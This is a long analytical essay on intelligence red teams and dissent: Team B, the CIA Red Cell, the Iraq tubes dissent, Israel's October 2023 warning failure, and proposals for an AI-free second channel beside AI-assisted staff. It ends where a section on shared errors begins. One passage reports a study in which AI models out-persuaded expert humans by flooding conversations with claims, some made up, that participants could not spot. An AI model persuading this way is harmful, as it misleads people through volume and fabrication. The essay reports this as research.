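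Fear of politicians does not explain the consensus well. Between March and July 2023, Aman sent Netanyahu four letters warning that Israel's internal political conflict was weakening its deterrence, but its assessment of Hamas in Gaza stayed the same. Disagreeing with colleagues may have been harder than disagreeing with politicians. Kuperwasser says that intelligence staff who challenged the accepted view were firmly suppressed. Hanauer and Connell also blame Aman's rigid hierarchy, in which officers were especially dismissive of female analysts and border sentries.

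The last explanation, that the department drew on the same collection as everyone else, accounts for only part of the failure. It might explain why the officer had no operational detail, but he still reached a different conclusion from the research division. He cited diplomatic and political developments that anyone could follow in the news, so analysts without secret material could have made a similar case. On 25 August, Saleh al-Arouri, a senior Hamas leader, warned in an interview of a major regional war and spoke of exploiting Israel's internal divisions. INSS in Tel Aviv published an analysis of the interview three days later, but according to Bar-Joseph it made no impression on the intelligence services.

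### The night before the attack

By the time of the crisis, the control department had even less chance of changing minds. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) draws on interviews and on officers who knew the army's unpublished investigation material. It reports that at 3:20 a.m. on 7 October an aide told the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, that Hamas fighters had activated Israeli SIM cards, which Israeli intelligence treated as a possible sign of a raid. The aide added that all intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in routine mode.

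Halevi was suspicious. He wrote "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page and listed what Hamas might do, including a landing by sea and an attack through a tunnel but not a mass invasion across the fence. He then spoke by telephone conference with Finkelman, his own bureau chief, the operations chief and an intelligence aide. None of them had the job of arguing that the reassuring explanation was wrong. The participants also worried that visible preparations would reveal their sources, so they ordered only limited reinforcements.

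Amit Saar, who headed the research division, later said that he could not have changed the accepted view of Hamas overnight. This is a problem for any group that would start work only when a crisis begins, because leaders probably need to know an alternative view beforehand to recognise the evidence for it during the crisis. The head of the Devil's Advocate department had presented his alternative view at least ten days earlier, but even that was late, because the belief that Hamas was deterred had been forming since 2021.

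### Technology and the loss of expertise

Many critics blame Aman's reliance on technology, and the army's own summary, quoted by Bar-Joseph, supports some of that criticism. It found that dependence on one secret signals-intelligence tool had for years reduced the weight given to other sources in warning. Aman had stopped running agents in Gaza more than a decade before the war and had disbanded its open-source unit in 2021. Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to the walkie-talkies that Hamas used in training.

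The claim about language and culture rests more on Kuperwasser's judgement. He writes that fewer researchers had a thorough command of Arabic or an academic grounding in Islam and the Middle East than before, and that Aman therefore understood less about how Hamas saw the world. He attributes this partly to short postings and a career structure that discouraged specialisation. He also finds much truth in the argument that technical intelligence and the demand for strike targets weakened older skills, and he wants a commission of inquiry to examine it.

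If he is right, removing a tool would not restore the missing knowledge. A human-only cell staffed with the same officers would have had no better idea of what Hamas's leaders believed. According to Kuperwasser, Aman also did not use red teams after the fighting of 2021 to look at the situation as Hamas would. The September notes seem to have done more to argue that an assessment was wrong than to work out what the adversary would do instead, which is harder.

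### Proposals for a stronger critic

After the attack, the head of Aman decided to strengthen the control department. The Jerusalem Post contributor wants a more independent body, created by law and outside the defence establishment. It would report to the prime minister, the defence minister, the security cabinet and a parliamentary committee, and would have access to raw data from every agency. He would equip it with AI, because he doubts that people alone could read enough to find what Aman had missed. This is close to the opposite of an AI-free channel, although both aim for a judgement that does not depend on how the main staff filters information.

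More staff and a higher reporting line would help critics build a better case, but neither would make anyone answer it. Gerber's rule for American war plans, under which planners must write down why they set a red team's findings aside, might have forced Aman to deal with the September notes. It would not have guaranteed a better decision, because officers who were sure that Israel had deterred Hamas could have quickly written a confident reply.

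## Team B in 1976 and the CIA Red Cell after 2001

After the October 1973 war, which led Israel to set up its control department, William Colby, the director of the CIA and head of American intelligence, proposed a devil's advocate for his own analysts. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the CIA's journal, the agencies never created a unit or procedure for it. But the failed attempt later influenced the Red Cell, a small group of contrarian analysts that the CIA formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the intervening years, in 1976, a group of outsiders known as Team B received the CIA's secret material on Soviet nuclear forces and wrote a rival estimate.

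### Who asked for Team B

US intelligence agencies wrote a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces every year, and it could affect arms-control talks and tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought these estimates understated the Soviet build-up. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) begins its account in August 1975, when the board's chairman asked President Gerald Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested with the unanimous support of the other agency heads that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated its request in April 1976. George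 H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

Bush and the board set up three B Teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another Soviet air defences, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what Soviet leaders wanted to achieve with their forces. "Team B" nearly always refers to the Pipes panel. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) names Paul Wolfowitz, Seymour Weiss, William Van Cleave and two generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham, among those at the panel's first meeting on 18 August. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, who later joined.

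Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate committee wrote that the advisory board took an active role in choosing them. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insisted that he had picked every member, with Bush's approval, and had not met anyone on the board before joining. Both accounts may be right, since the committee was describing all three panels and Pipes only his own.

The official estimators and the B Teams drafted their papers separately, with only occasional contact, and then met formally three times to argue. They had far more time than a crisis allows. The Pipes panel first met in August and reported in December.

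### What the Pipes panel concluded

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints long excerpts from the panel's report. The panel's mandate was to see whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates allowed, and it concluded that one could.

The panel's main charge was mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence. The panel argued that the estimators had assumed Soviet leaders felt the same. It said the estimators counted missiles with satellites and other sensors, interpreted the totals through American ideas, and gave too little weight to what Soviet leaders and officers said and wrote. Pipes pointed out that Soviet military journals discussed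 how to win a nuclear war, and that strict censorship made these journals official statements.

The panel concluded that Moscow wanted superiority in every branch of arms and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It described détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, as a Soviet means of competing with the United States. It thought a short-term threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

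It also offered reasons why the estimators had gone wrong. They knew their judgements could affect the arms talks, and civilian agencies tended to soften the military agencies' gloomier views. The estimators also assessed each weapon programme separately, so they could dismiss each one as minor and never consider them together. The last criticism is useful whatever one thinks of the panel's conclusions, because any staff that divides its subject among specialists can make the same mistake.

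### What happened to the official estimate

The agencies' estimate of 21 December 1976 was more pessimistic than its predecessors. Raymond Garthoff traces the changes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the estimates published by the CIA. The main text said that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came. Military intelligence services thought this too mild and wrote in dissent that Moscow sought a dominant position in the world. The State Department dissented because it thought the text too strong, and doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain over the next ten years that would substantially change their behaviour.

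Pipes claimed much of the credit, writing that the CIA's analysts stopped mirror-imaging and that Team B rescued minority views that had appeared only in footnotes. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small. In his account, the panel encouraged Air Force intelligence chiefs who already agreed with it and made some of the CIA's wording more cautious. He adds that when later estimates came to match the panel's specific criticisms, it was because of new evidence.

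The record mostly supports Garthoff, although he was writing for the agency that Team B had attacked. The military services had written a similar dissent in 1974, two years before the panel met. By the March 1980 estimate, the CIA was again describing "approximate nuclear parity".

Team B probably had more influence outside the estimate than on it. Details leaked, most prominently to The New York Times on 26 December, a few weeks before Jimmy Carter became president. The Senate committee could not establish who had leaked them, and it thought the garbled press accounts had reduced the value of the exercise. But Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in February 1978 that the panel's view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Pipes said the panel had mainly put into words doubts that were already spreading.

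### Which claims held up

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong, and that its errors on specific points always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. These are some of his examples:

| Subject | Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile | Criticised the estimate that the programme would stay small | Moscow deployed none |
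| SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile | Possible upgrade to intercontinental range was a "serious concern" | Moscow upgraded none |
| Mobile defence against missiles | Moscow would field one | It did not |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not restrain strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

In one case, American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without sound. The panel treated this lack of evidence as a warning, but no such threat appeared.

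Later interviews with former Soviet officials also undermine Team B's central claim about Soviet intentions. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), the high command believed it had to avoid using nuclear weapons under any circumstances. A Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Nobody in the leadership believed the ideological claim that the country could survive one. The defence industry, more than the generals, had driven the growth in the number of weapons. Excerpts on History News Network add that Soviet leaders felt insecure even when they had more long-range missiles than the United States, because they thought American intentions were aggressive.

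Former officials have some reason to describe themselves as cautious, but the interviews suggest that the panel took published doctrine too literally. The estimators were closer to the truth in assuming that Soviet leaders thought much as Americans did about whether anyone could win a nuclear war.

The panel's criticism of past estimates was better supported. In 1964 the estimators predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. The Air Force disagreed, but its own forecast was only 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. Garthoff attributes such errors partly to an assumption that Moscow would settle for a force just large enough to deter, which is close to what Team B alleged.

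But by 1969 the estimators had already accepted that Moscow wanted at least rough parity, and from the mid-1970s their estimates generally overstated the threat. The Senate committee complained that the panel spent much of its effort on old estimates, though the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The panel therefore pushed the estimators further from a mistake they had largely stopped making. Any group that bases its criticisms on past failures risks doing the same.

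### A panel chosen for its views

The committee thought outsiders could legitimately review the estimates. It objected to how the board and Bush had set up this review, with a panel drawn from one part of the range of opinion and "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It found the two technical panels more useful because each side conceded some points. The committee did not judge who was right about the Soviet Union, so its praise concerns the quality of the exchange.

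Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Garthoff notes that some of the board's members were then helping organise a campaign against détente and the arms-control talks. Hart also argued that the estimates already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. The CIA weakened its own side by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous opponents.

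Team B's defenders had a reasonable answer to the charge of bias. Moynihan argued that an exercise meant to find out why past estimates had misled people should recruit critics of those estimates. A similar panel in 1962, he wrote, would have included sceptics of the "missile gap", the mistaken belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. He also said that the people under criticism would call any panel biased. Senator Malcolm Wallop said that nobody could judge the quality of two opposing estimates without asking which was correct. Pipes compared the panel to a doctor, whose motives have no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. He also distrusted the inquiry because the man who drafted the committee's report had recently retired from the CIA and later went back to work there.

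People who already doubt an assessment can be good at finding its weak points. But their disagreement, like that of a unit that always contradicts, is predictable, so it is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. A leader who treats it as new information can be misled. To judge the estimate, the leader has to weigh their arguments one by one, which few leaders have time to do.

The mandate made this worse, because nobody commissioned a panel to test whether there was a good case that the Soviet threat was smaller than the estimates said. Such a panel could probably have written an equally confident report, and it would have been more accurate on bombers, mobile missiles and military spending. Garthoff thinks an imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. Moynihan judged a line of argument by how well it "has predicted and explained recent events", and Team B did badly on that test in the following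 decade.

An AI-free channel could repeat the mistake if the agency filled it with volunteers who dislike language models, because they might reject the assisted staff's conclusions out of habit. The agency would do better to choose members for their knowledge of the country or weapon in question, without asking what they think of the prevailing assessment or of AI.

After 2001, the George W. Bush administration found official threat assessments on Iraq too cautious and set up a small Pentagon cell, patterned on Team B, to re-examine links between terrorist groups and their sponsors.

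### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA created the Red Cell to find threats that its ordinary analysts had not thought of. George Tenet, then head of the agency, feared that he was not getting enough creativity from his officers, according to Time's *Failures of Intelligence*. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* dates the unit to 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks, while The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* dates it to 13 September. Both dates fit an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria, in which Tenet made the decision on the evening of the 12th and Jami Miscik, a senior manager, formed the unit with two senior analysts the next morning. Tenet told the unit to "tell me things others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

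Unlike the Pipes panel, the Red Cell consisted mainly of the CIA's own analysts. According to Clement, it was small and focused at first on terrorism. The Belfer Center's *CIA Red Cell*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, describes a senior unit with a mandate to provoke thought and challenge conventional wisdom on the full range of intelligence questions. Some members served for years, including Mark Henshaw, who spent three there and later wrote a novel about it.

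Two memos from 2010, which WikiLeaks published that year, show what this meant in practice. The first is about what might happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. It cited David Headley, an American who had scouted targets for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and suggested that other governments might become less willing to cooperate with Washington on detaining and handing over suspects. The memo could be useful even if nobody thought this was about to happen, because it let American officials consider what it would be like to have their own rules applied to them.

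The second memo dealt with European support for the war in Afghanistan. French and German leaders had been able to keep troops there partly because voters paid little attention, and the Red Cell warned that a bloody summer could change that. It also suggested messages that might win over each public and proposed using Afghan women as spokespeople. The cell had moved from challenging an assumption to advising on persuasion, which went beyond its mandate.

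Team B offered its conclusions as a better estimate, but a Red Cell memo is openly speculative, so a reader is less likely to mistake it for the agency's judgement. Being speculative also makes a memo easy to read with interest and then put aside. Neither leaked memo records what any official did in response, and there is little public evidence that the cell changed any decisions. No one can score the cell's accuracy either, because it raises possibilities without giving odds. Tenet's successors kept the cell going, which suggests that they found it worth its small cost.

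### What the 2004 law required

Congress wrote alternative analysis into law in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also created the post of director of national intelligence. Section 1017 required the director to set up a process, and assign a person or office to run it, so that agencies would conduct alternative analysis of their products "as appropriate". Other sections required one official to check whether finished intelligence met professional standards, including the use of alternatives, and another to hear analysts' concerns about politicised or biased work.

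The act left intelligence agencies free to decide how and when to do red-team analysis, so *What do Red Teams do?*, a post on a red-teaming blog, overstates the requirement when it says every agency had to have a red team after the attacks. The director's office carried out the act largely through Directive 203, first issued in 2007. According to Gerber, the 2015 revision added the requirement to record why an alternative was set aside.

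This put an alternative in front of every reader without requiring new units. It also allowed the analyst who wrote the main assessment to write the alternative, having already decided against it. The military did create some separate teams. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the one at Central Command, where Gerber later served, in 2006.

### How such units end

Leaders can close a unit of critics with little immediate harm, because its value lies in preventing mistakes that might not have happened anyway. Carter abolished the advisory board behind Team B early in his presidency. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment lasted much longer. It began comparing the long-term military power of the United States and its rivals in 1973, and Andrew Marshall led it until 2015. Britain later set up a similar office. In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office closed and its staff moved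 to other work. The department said it wanted to focus resources on the most pressing national security challenges. Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with his priorities, so a successor may take up some of its work, though perhaps with less freedom to question those priorities.

The Army's red-team school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, had taught officers since 2004 to spot biases and test assumptions. Gerber dates its closure to 2021. Lex Oren Jr., an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, writes in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army defunded it in October 2021 and moved the $2.5 million to other priorities. The Forbes article he cites came out in October 2020, so it could only have reported a plan. The Army most likely decided to defund the school in 2020 and stopped the money when the fiscal year ended in September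 2021. Other priorities are the only reason these accounts give for the closure, though Gerber adds that red teams in general had suffered from lack of time, tight resources and resistance to being challenged. In September 2024, Oren found 235 positions for certified red-teamers in the entire Army, including the National Guard and Reserve.

A former student of the school, writing as logos52, calls the closure "100% justified" in *On Red Team's Closure*, although he says the training made him a better analyst. He argues that the methods required weeks of workshops, treated busy commanders as if they ran a think tank, and often slowed decisions as leaders hesitated over events that nobody had foreseen. He says language models can now produce dozens of good red-team criticisms in minutes, so the scarce skill is judging which criticisms matter and when to stop analysing and decide. He would have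 kept about a fifth of the programme and rebuilt the rest around speed and AI tools.

He is probably right that objections are now easy to produce. Team B needed months and a group of eminent people to make a case against the official estimate, while a staff officer with a language model could draft one in a morning. But if judgement is the bottleneck, the Army has more reason to train people in it, perhaps in shorter courses than the old school gave.

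Oren wants the Army to reopen a formal school and put trained red-teamers in divisions, brigades and battalions. They would take part in every step of planning, not only the wargame in which a staff compares its options. He argues that AI cannot yet replace them, but his evidence is a 2023 test in which ChatGPT suggested sound individual moves in a wargame without a coherent strategy. Models have improved so much since then that the test is a poor guide to current ones. He is more convincing about what people contribute. Reservists, for example, bring knowledge from civilian careers that regular officers lack.

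To keep costs down, Oren would make red-teaming an extra duty for existing staff. They would still do their normal jobs under the same commander, who would probably write their evaluations. A captain in that position would have to tell the person responsible for his next promotion that the plan was wrong, much as the head of Israel's control department does.

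## The 2002 Iraq estimate and whether leaders heed dissent

Two American agencies disagreed in writing with the main intelligence assessment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably for something else. Neither agency answered to the CIA, and both were right about the tubes. President George W. Bush received a one-page summary that included their view, but he still cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme.

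### Where the dissents stood

Members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in September 2002, during the debate over military action. The agencies had never written one on the subject. They finished it in about three weeks instead of the usual months, according to the committee's 2004 *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

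In the opening pages of *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A note in parentheses referred readers to INR's alternative view at the end of the judgements.

The nuclear argument relied on the tubes. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium a bomb needs. They cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the tubes, along with attempts to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" of a uranium enrichment effort. The Department of Energy's dissent followed in a single bracketed sentence. The department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme but thought the tubes probably weren't part of it.

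INR's dissent ran to about 300 words and came after the other judgements. INR accepted Energy's technical assessment of the tubes and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It noted that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. INR conceded that Iraq might be pursuing a full nuclear programme but found the evidence inadequate, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. In a longer version in an annex on page 84, INR also called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

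The Air Force's intelligence chief also dissented, on whether Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. But no agency dissented in the key judgements from the false claim that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. That claim relied heavily on a source who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. The Department of Energy had centrifuge experts and the Air Force knew about drones, but no agency had specialists of its own who could contradict the evidence on biological weapons.

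### Who read them

*What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that Bush received the one-page summary in early October 2002. According to the summary's text, as quoted in Mother Jones, INR and Energy's intelligence branch "believe that the tubes more likely are intended for conventional weapons." About three months later, Bush told the country in his State of the Union speech that Iraq had tried to buy the tubes for nuclear weapons production.

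In 2004, administration officials told The New York Times that they had relied on repeated assurances from George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, that the tubes were for centrifuges. They also noted that the agencies, including Energy, largely agreed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Tenet said he had made clear to the White House that the nuclear case was weaker than the chemical and biological one, and that the agencies had shared the alternative views on the tubes.

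The officials had an interest in blaming Tenet, but their explanation is plausible. A president has some reason to go with the majority when two agencies doubt one piece of evidence, most others accept it, and one of the doubters still agrees with the conclusion. Energy's agreement about the programme probably weakened its dissent about the tubes. INR's doubts went further, and its head, Carl Ford, also raised them with administration officials, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

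The public saw less of the dissent. On 4 October, three days after the classified estimate, Tenet published an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The Senate committee found in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* that the paper's key judgements were almost identical to the classified ones. The committee's line-by-line comparison, *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate*, shows that the published version lacked the words "We judge" and the pointer to INR's view, so its first sentence read as fact rather than as an opinion that some agencies disputed. Further down, the paper attributed doubts about the tubes to unnamed specialists.

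The White House released excerpts of the classified text in July 2003, four months after the invasion, and the Parliament of Australia later printed them with the missing words underlined. By the time of the release, some of the disagreement was public. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that had helped expose it, wrote that the administration admitted there was dissent but tried to discredit the dissenting analyses. Several government analysts told the group they were under pressure not to speak publicly.

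### What the inquiries concluded

Bush's commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in March 2005. Its first nuclear finding was that the agencies' judgement "hinged chiefly" on the tubes and that most agencies had misread what the tubes were for (reprinted in OnTheIssues, 2005). Energy's position therefore looks odd, because the department rejected the most important evidence but kept the conclusion. An Energy analyst told the commission that the department had not wanted to contradict the judgement before the war. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes a senior intelligence officer telling the commission that Energy's position had "made sense politically".

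The Department of Energy's technical work was better than its conclusion. According to the estimate's main text, Iraq had agreed to pay premium prices for the tubes, which suggested they had an important purpose. But Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* reports that Energy had asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes and received a higher price than Iraq's. It also describes the department's analysts as effectively shut out of the process.

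The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgements. But it found an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom", and it said the daily reports to the president seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested. These conditions can discourage dissent even when nobody threatens analysts.

The commission could not examine whether Bush and his advisers weighed the dissents properly. According to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, its members wrote that they were "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" they received. The commission's report therefore explains how analysts went wrong much better than it explains why a correct dissent made so little difference.

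### Assigned and authentic dissent in the laboratory

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tested how disagreement affects people's thinking. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, which she ran in 1998, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each chose the victim's compensation from eight bands, the highest being over $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000.

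The messages that seemed to come from the other participants were scripted. Two of the supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed as well or argued for high compensation. In some groups, participants understood that the third person really held this opinion. In others, they saw the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

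Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced authentic dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't hope to change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they treat the exchange differently.

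The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. One kept her real opinion hidden, another openly agreed with the majority but argued the opposite, and the third openly believed what she had been told to argue. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only the authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, even though the devil's advocate who believed her own argument used the same script.

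If this holds outside the laboratory, ordering people to disagree can lead readers to discount their disagreement even when it is sincere. Readers may have discounted the Israeli control department's warnings of September 2023 partly for this reason. An AI-free channel has an advantage because it has no duty to disagree, but giving it a name like "red cell" could remove that advantage.

Nemeth also argues, in the same article and in her review *Minority Influence Theory*, that dissent widens people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That would partly answer the complaint that a usually wrong unit wastes a general's time. But her participants, unlike a general, had no competing demands on their time. She measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so the experiments don't show that a group with an authentic dissenter chooses the right policy more often. Her magazine account also omits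 the size of the differences.

### Advice from algorithms and from people

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested how future officers respond to advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and were allowed to change their answer. Some cadets read that the recommendation came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human analyst. The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

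The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues defined automation bias as switching to an algorithm's wrong answer on one of the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check it. This happened in 3.9% of the cadets' rounds with an algorithm and 9.0% of the comparison group's, including rounds in which the algorithm was right. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, adjusted for age, sex, AI knowledge and practice scores.

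The cadets did no better at accepting good advice. Algorithm aversion, which here means failing to switch to the algorithm's correct answer, occurred in 44.4% of their rounds and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably overstate distrust. In the public sample, 702 people each did five easier rounds, and an algorithm advised in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include people who kept their answer because the algorithm agreed with them.

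The labels are more relevant to a leader choosing between two assessments. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference among either the cadets or the young members of the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but that description made hardly any difference among the young members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain why the cadets did better, but they did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds, with a clear right answer, has little in common with deciding whether a neighbouring country means to attack.

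### AI against expert persuaders

A fluent assessment could persuade its reader simply by containing a lot of argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

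AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points, about four behind the AI in the same study. In the fourth experiment, participants could keep or give away a £1 bonus, and AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

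The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

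Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring for elections but not for a crisis, when the leader decides the same evening.

### Would a president react the same way?

None of these experiments tested a president, a minister or anyone who advises one. No published experiment appears to have had such people read a short human-written dissent beside a fluent AI-assisted assessment. Any answer has to rely on how leaders differ from online volunteers and cadets.

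Some differences should protect a leader. He knows more about the subject than a survey participant, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed people, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. He may have known the dissenter for years, while Hackenburg's persuaders were strangers. An analyst asks a model to help write an assessment, not to change the reader's mind. The leader usually reads the result without disputing it line by line.

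Other differences are less reassuring. To a busy leader, a document with 40 supporting points looks more thorough than a page with five. Someone arguing that the evidence is too thin, as INR did, has less to write than the side making the case. An AI-assisted staff could add another dozen plausible points overnight, and a small human-only team would not have time to check them. The briefer who presents both documents may also have helped write the longer one.

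The Iraq case also suggests that leaders may not act on dissent even when it is presented well. Bush received a summary of the disagreement over the tubes that he could have read in a minute. He may have weighed it and sided with the majority, or he may have already made up his mind.

### Remedies

Equal briefing time follows fairly directly from the experiment with the slowed-down AI. If each channel gets one page and ten minutes, the AI-assisted staff can't sway the leader by presenting more material, and the leader hears the dissent from someone who can answer questions. The drawbacks are that some true and useful points would be cut from the longer assessment, and that the human-only group would get half the leader's attention whether or not its record justifies it. An agency could reserve equal time for cases where the two judgements differ enough to change the decision, but someone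 would have to decide what counts as enough, and that person should not come from the main staff.

Delivering the human-only judgement first would let the leader consider it before the longer document frames the question. Participants in the aircraft experiment gave an answer before they saw any advice, and most kept it. This suggests that a leader's early judgement will be hard to change, which is useful if it is right, but if it is wrong the leader may resist a better-supported correction.

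Gerber wanted to require written replies to dissent on war plans. In 2002, such a rule might have made Energy explain what evidence for a nuclear programme remained after it discounted the tubes, and made the CIA respond to the manufacturer's quote. A language model could now fill a reply with more claims than the dissent contains, so a stricter rule would limit the reply to the length of the dissent. It would also require a named official to write the reply without AI and state what evidence would change their mind, so that the leader would know whom to question.

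In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, requires someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then questions them about it. She thinks this comes closer to authentic dissent than a ten-minute debate does. Several days is too long in most crises, but a staff could write such memos beforehand about the assumptions it relies on most, such as that an adversary's exercises are only exercises.

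The last idea is to hide which channel produced which text. Readers could not then dismiss the dissent because it came from the unit that always objects, or accept the other assessment because a trusted system helped produce it. The case for hiding only the AI label is weak, because cadets and the public responded about equally to algorithms and human analysts, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Leaders might also guess the author from the style, since participants rated the AI as more human when it wrote short messages slowly.

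Hiding the authors has a bigger drawback. A leader who doesn't know that one group worked without AI can't tell whether two matching judgements are independent, and can't question an anonymous analyst. Nemeth's results also suggest that dissent works best when the reader knows a real person believes it. A staff could hand over both texts unmarked, let the leader write down which points matter most, and only then name the authors and bring them into the room. This would take perhaps half an hour and could be tried first in an exercise with former ministers.

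## The Knight-Leveson experiment and its 2026 repeat with AI agents

A second assessment helps a leader only if the people who write it are wrong in different cases from the main staff. Software engineers have studied shared mistakes more closely than intelligence agencies have, because they can run dozens of programs through the same million tests and count every mistake. They have usually found that people who work separately still make many of the same mistakes, and two studies in 2026 found that AI models do too.

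### How often two channels are wrong together

If an AI-assisted staff and a human-only group each misjudge 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases.

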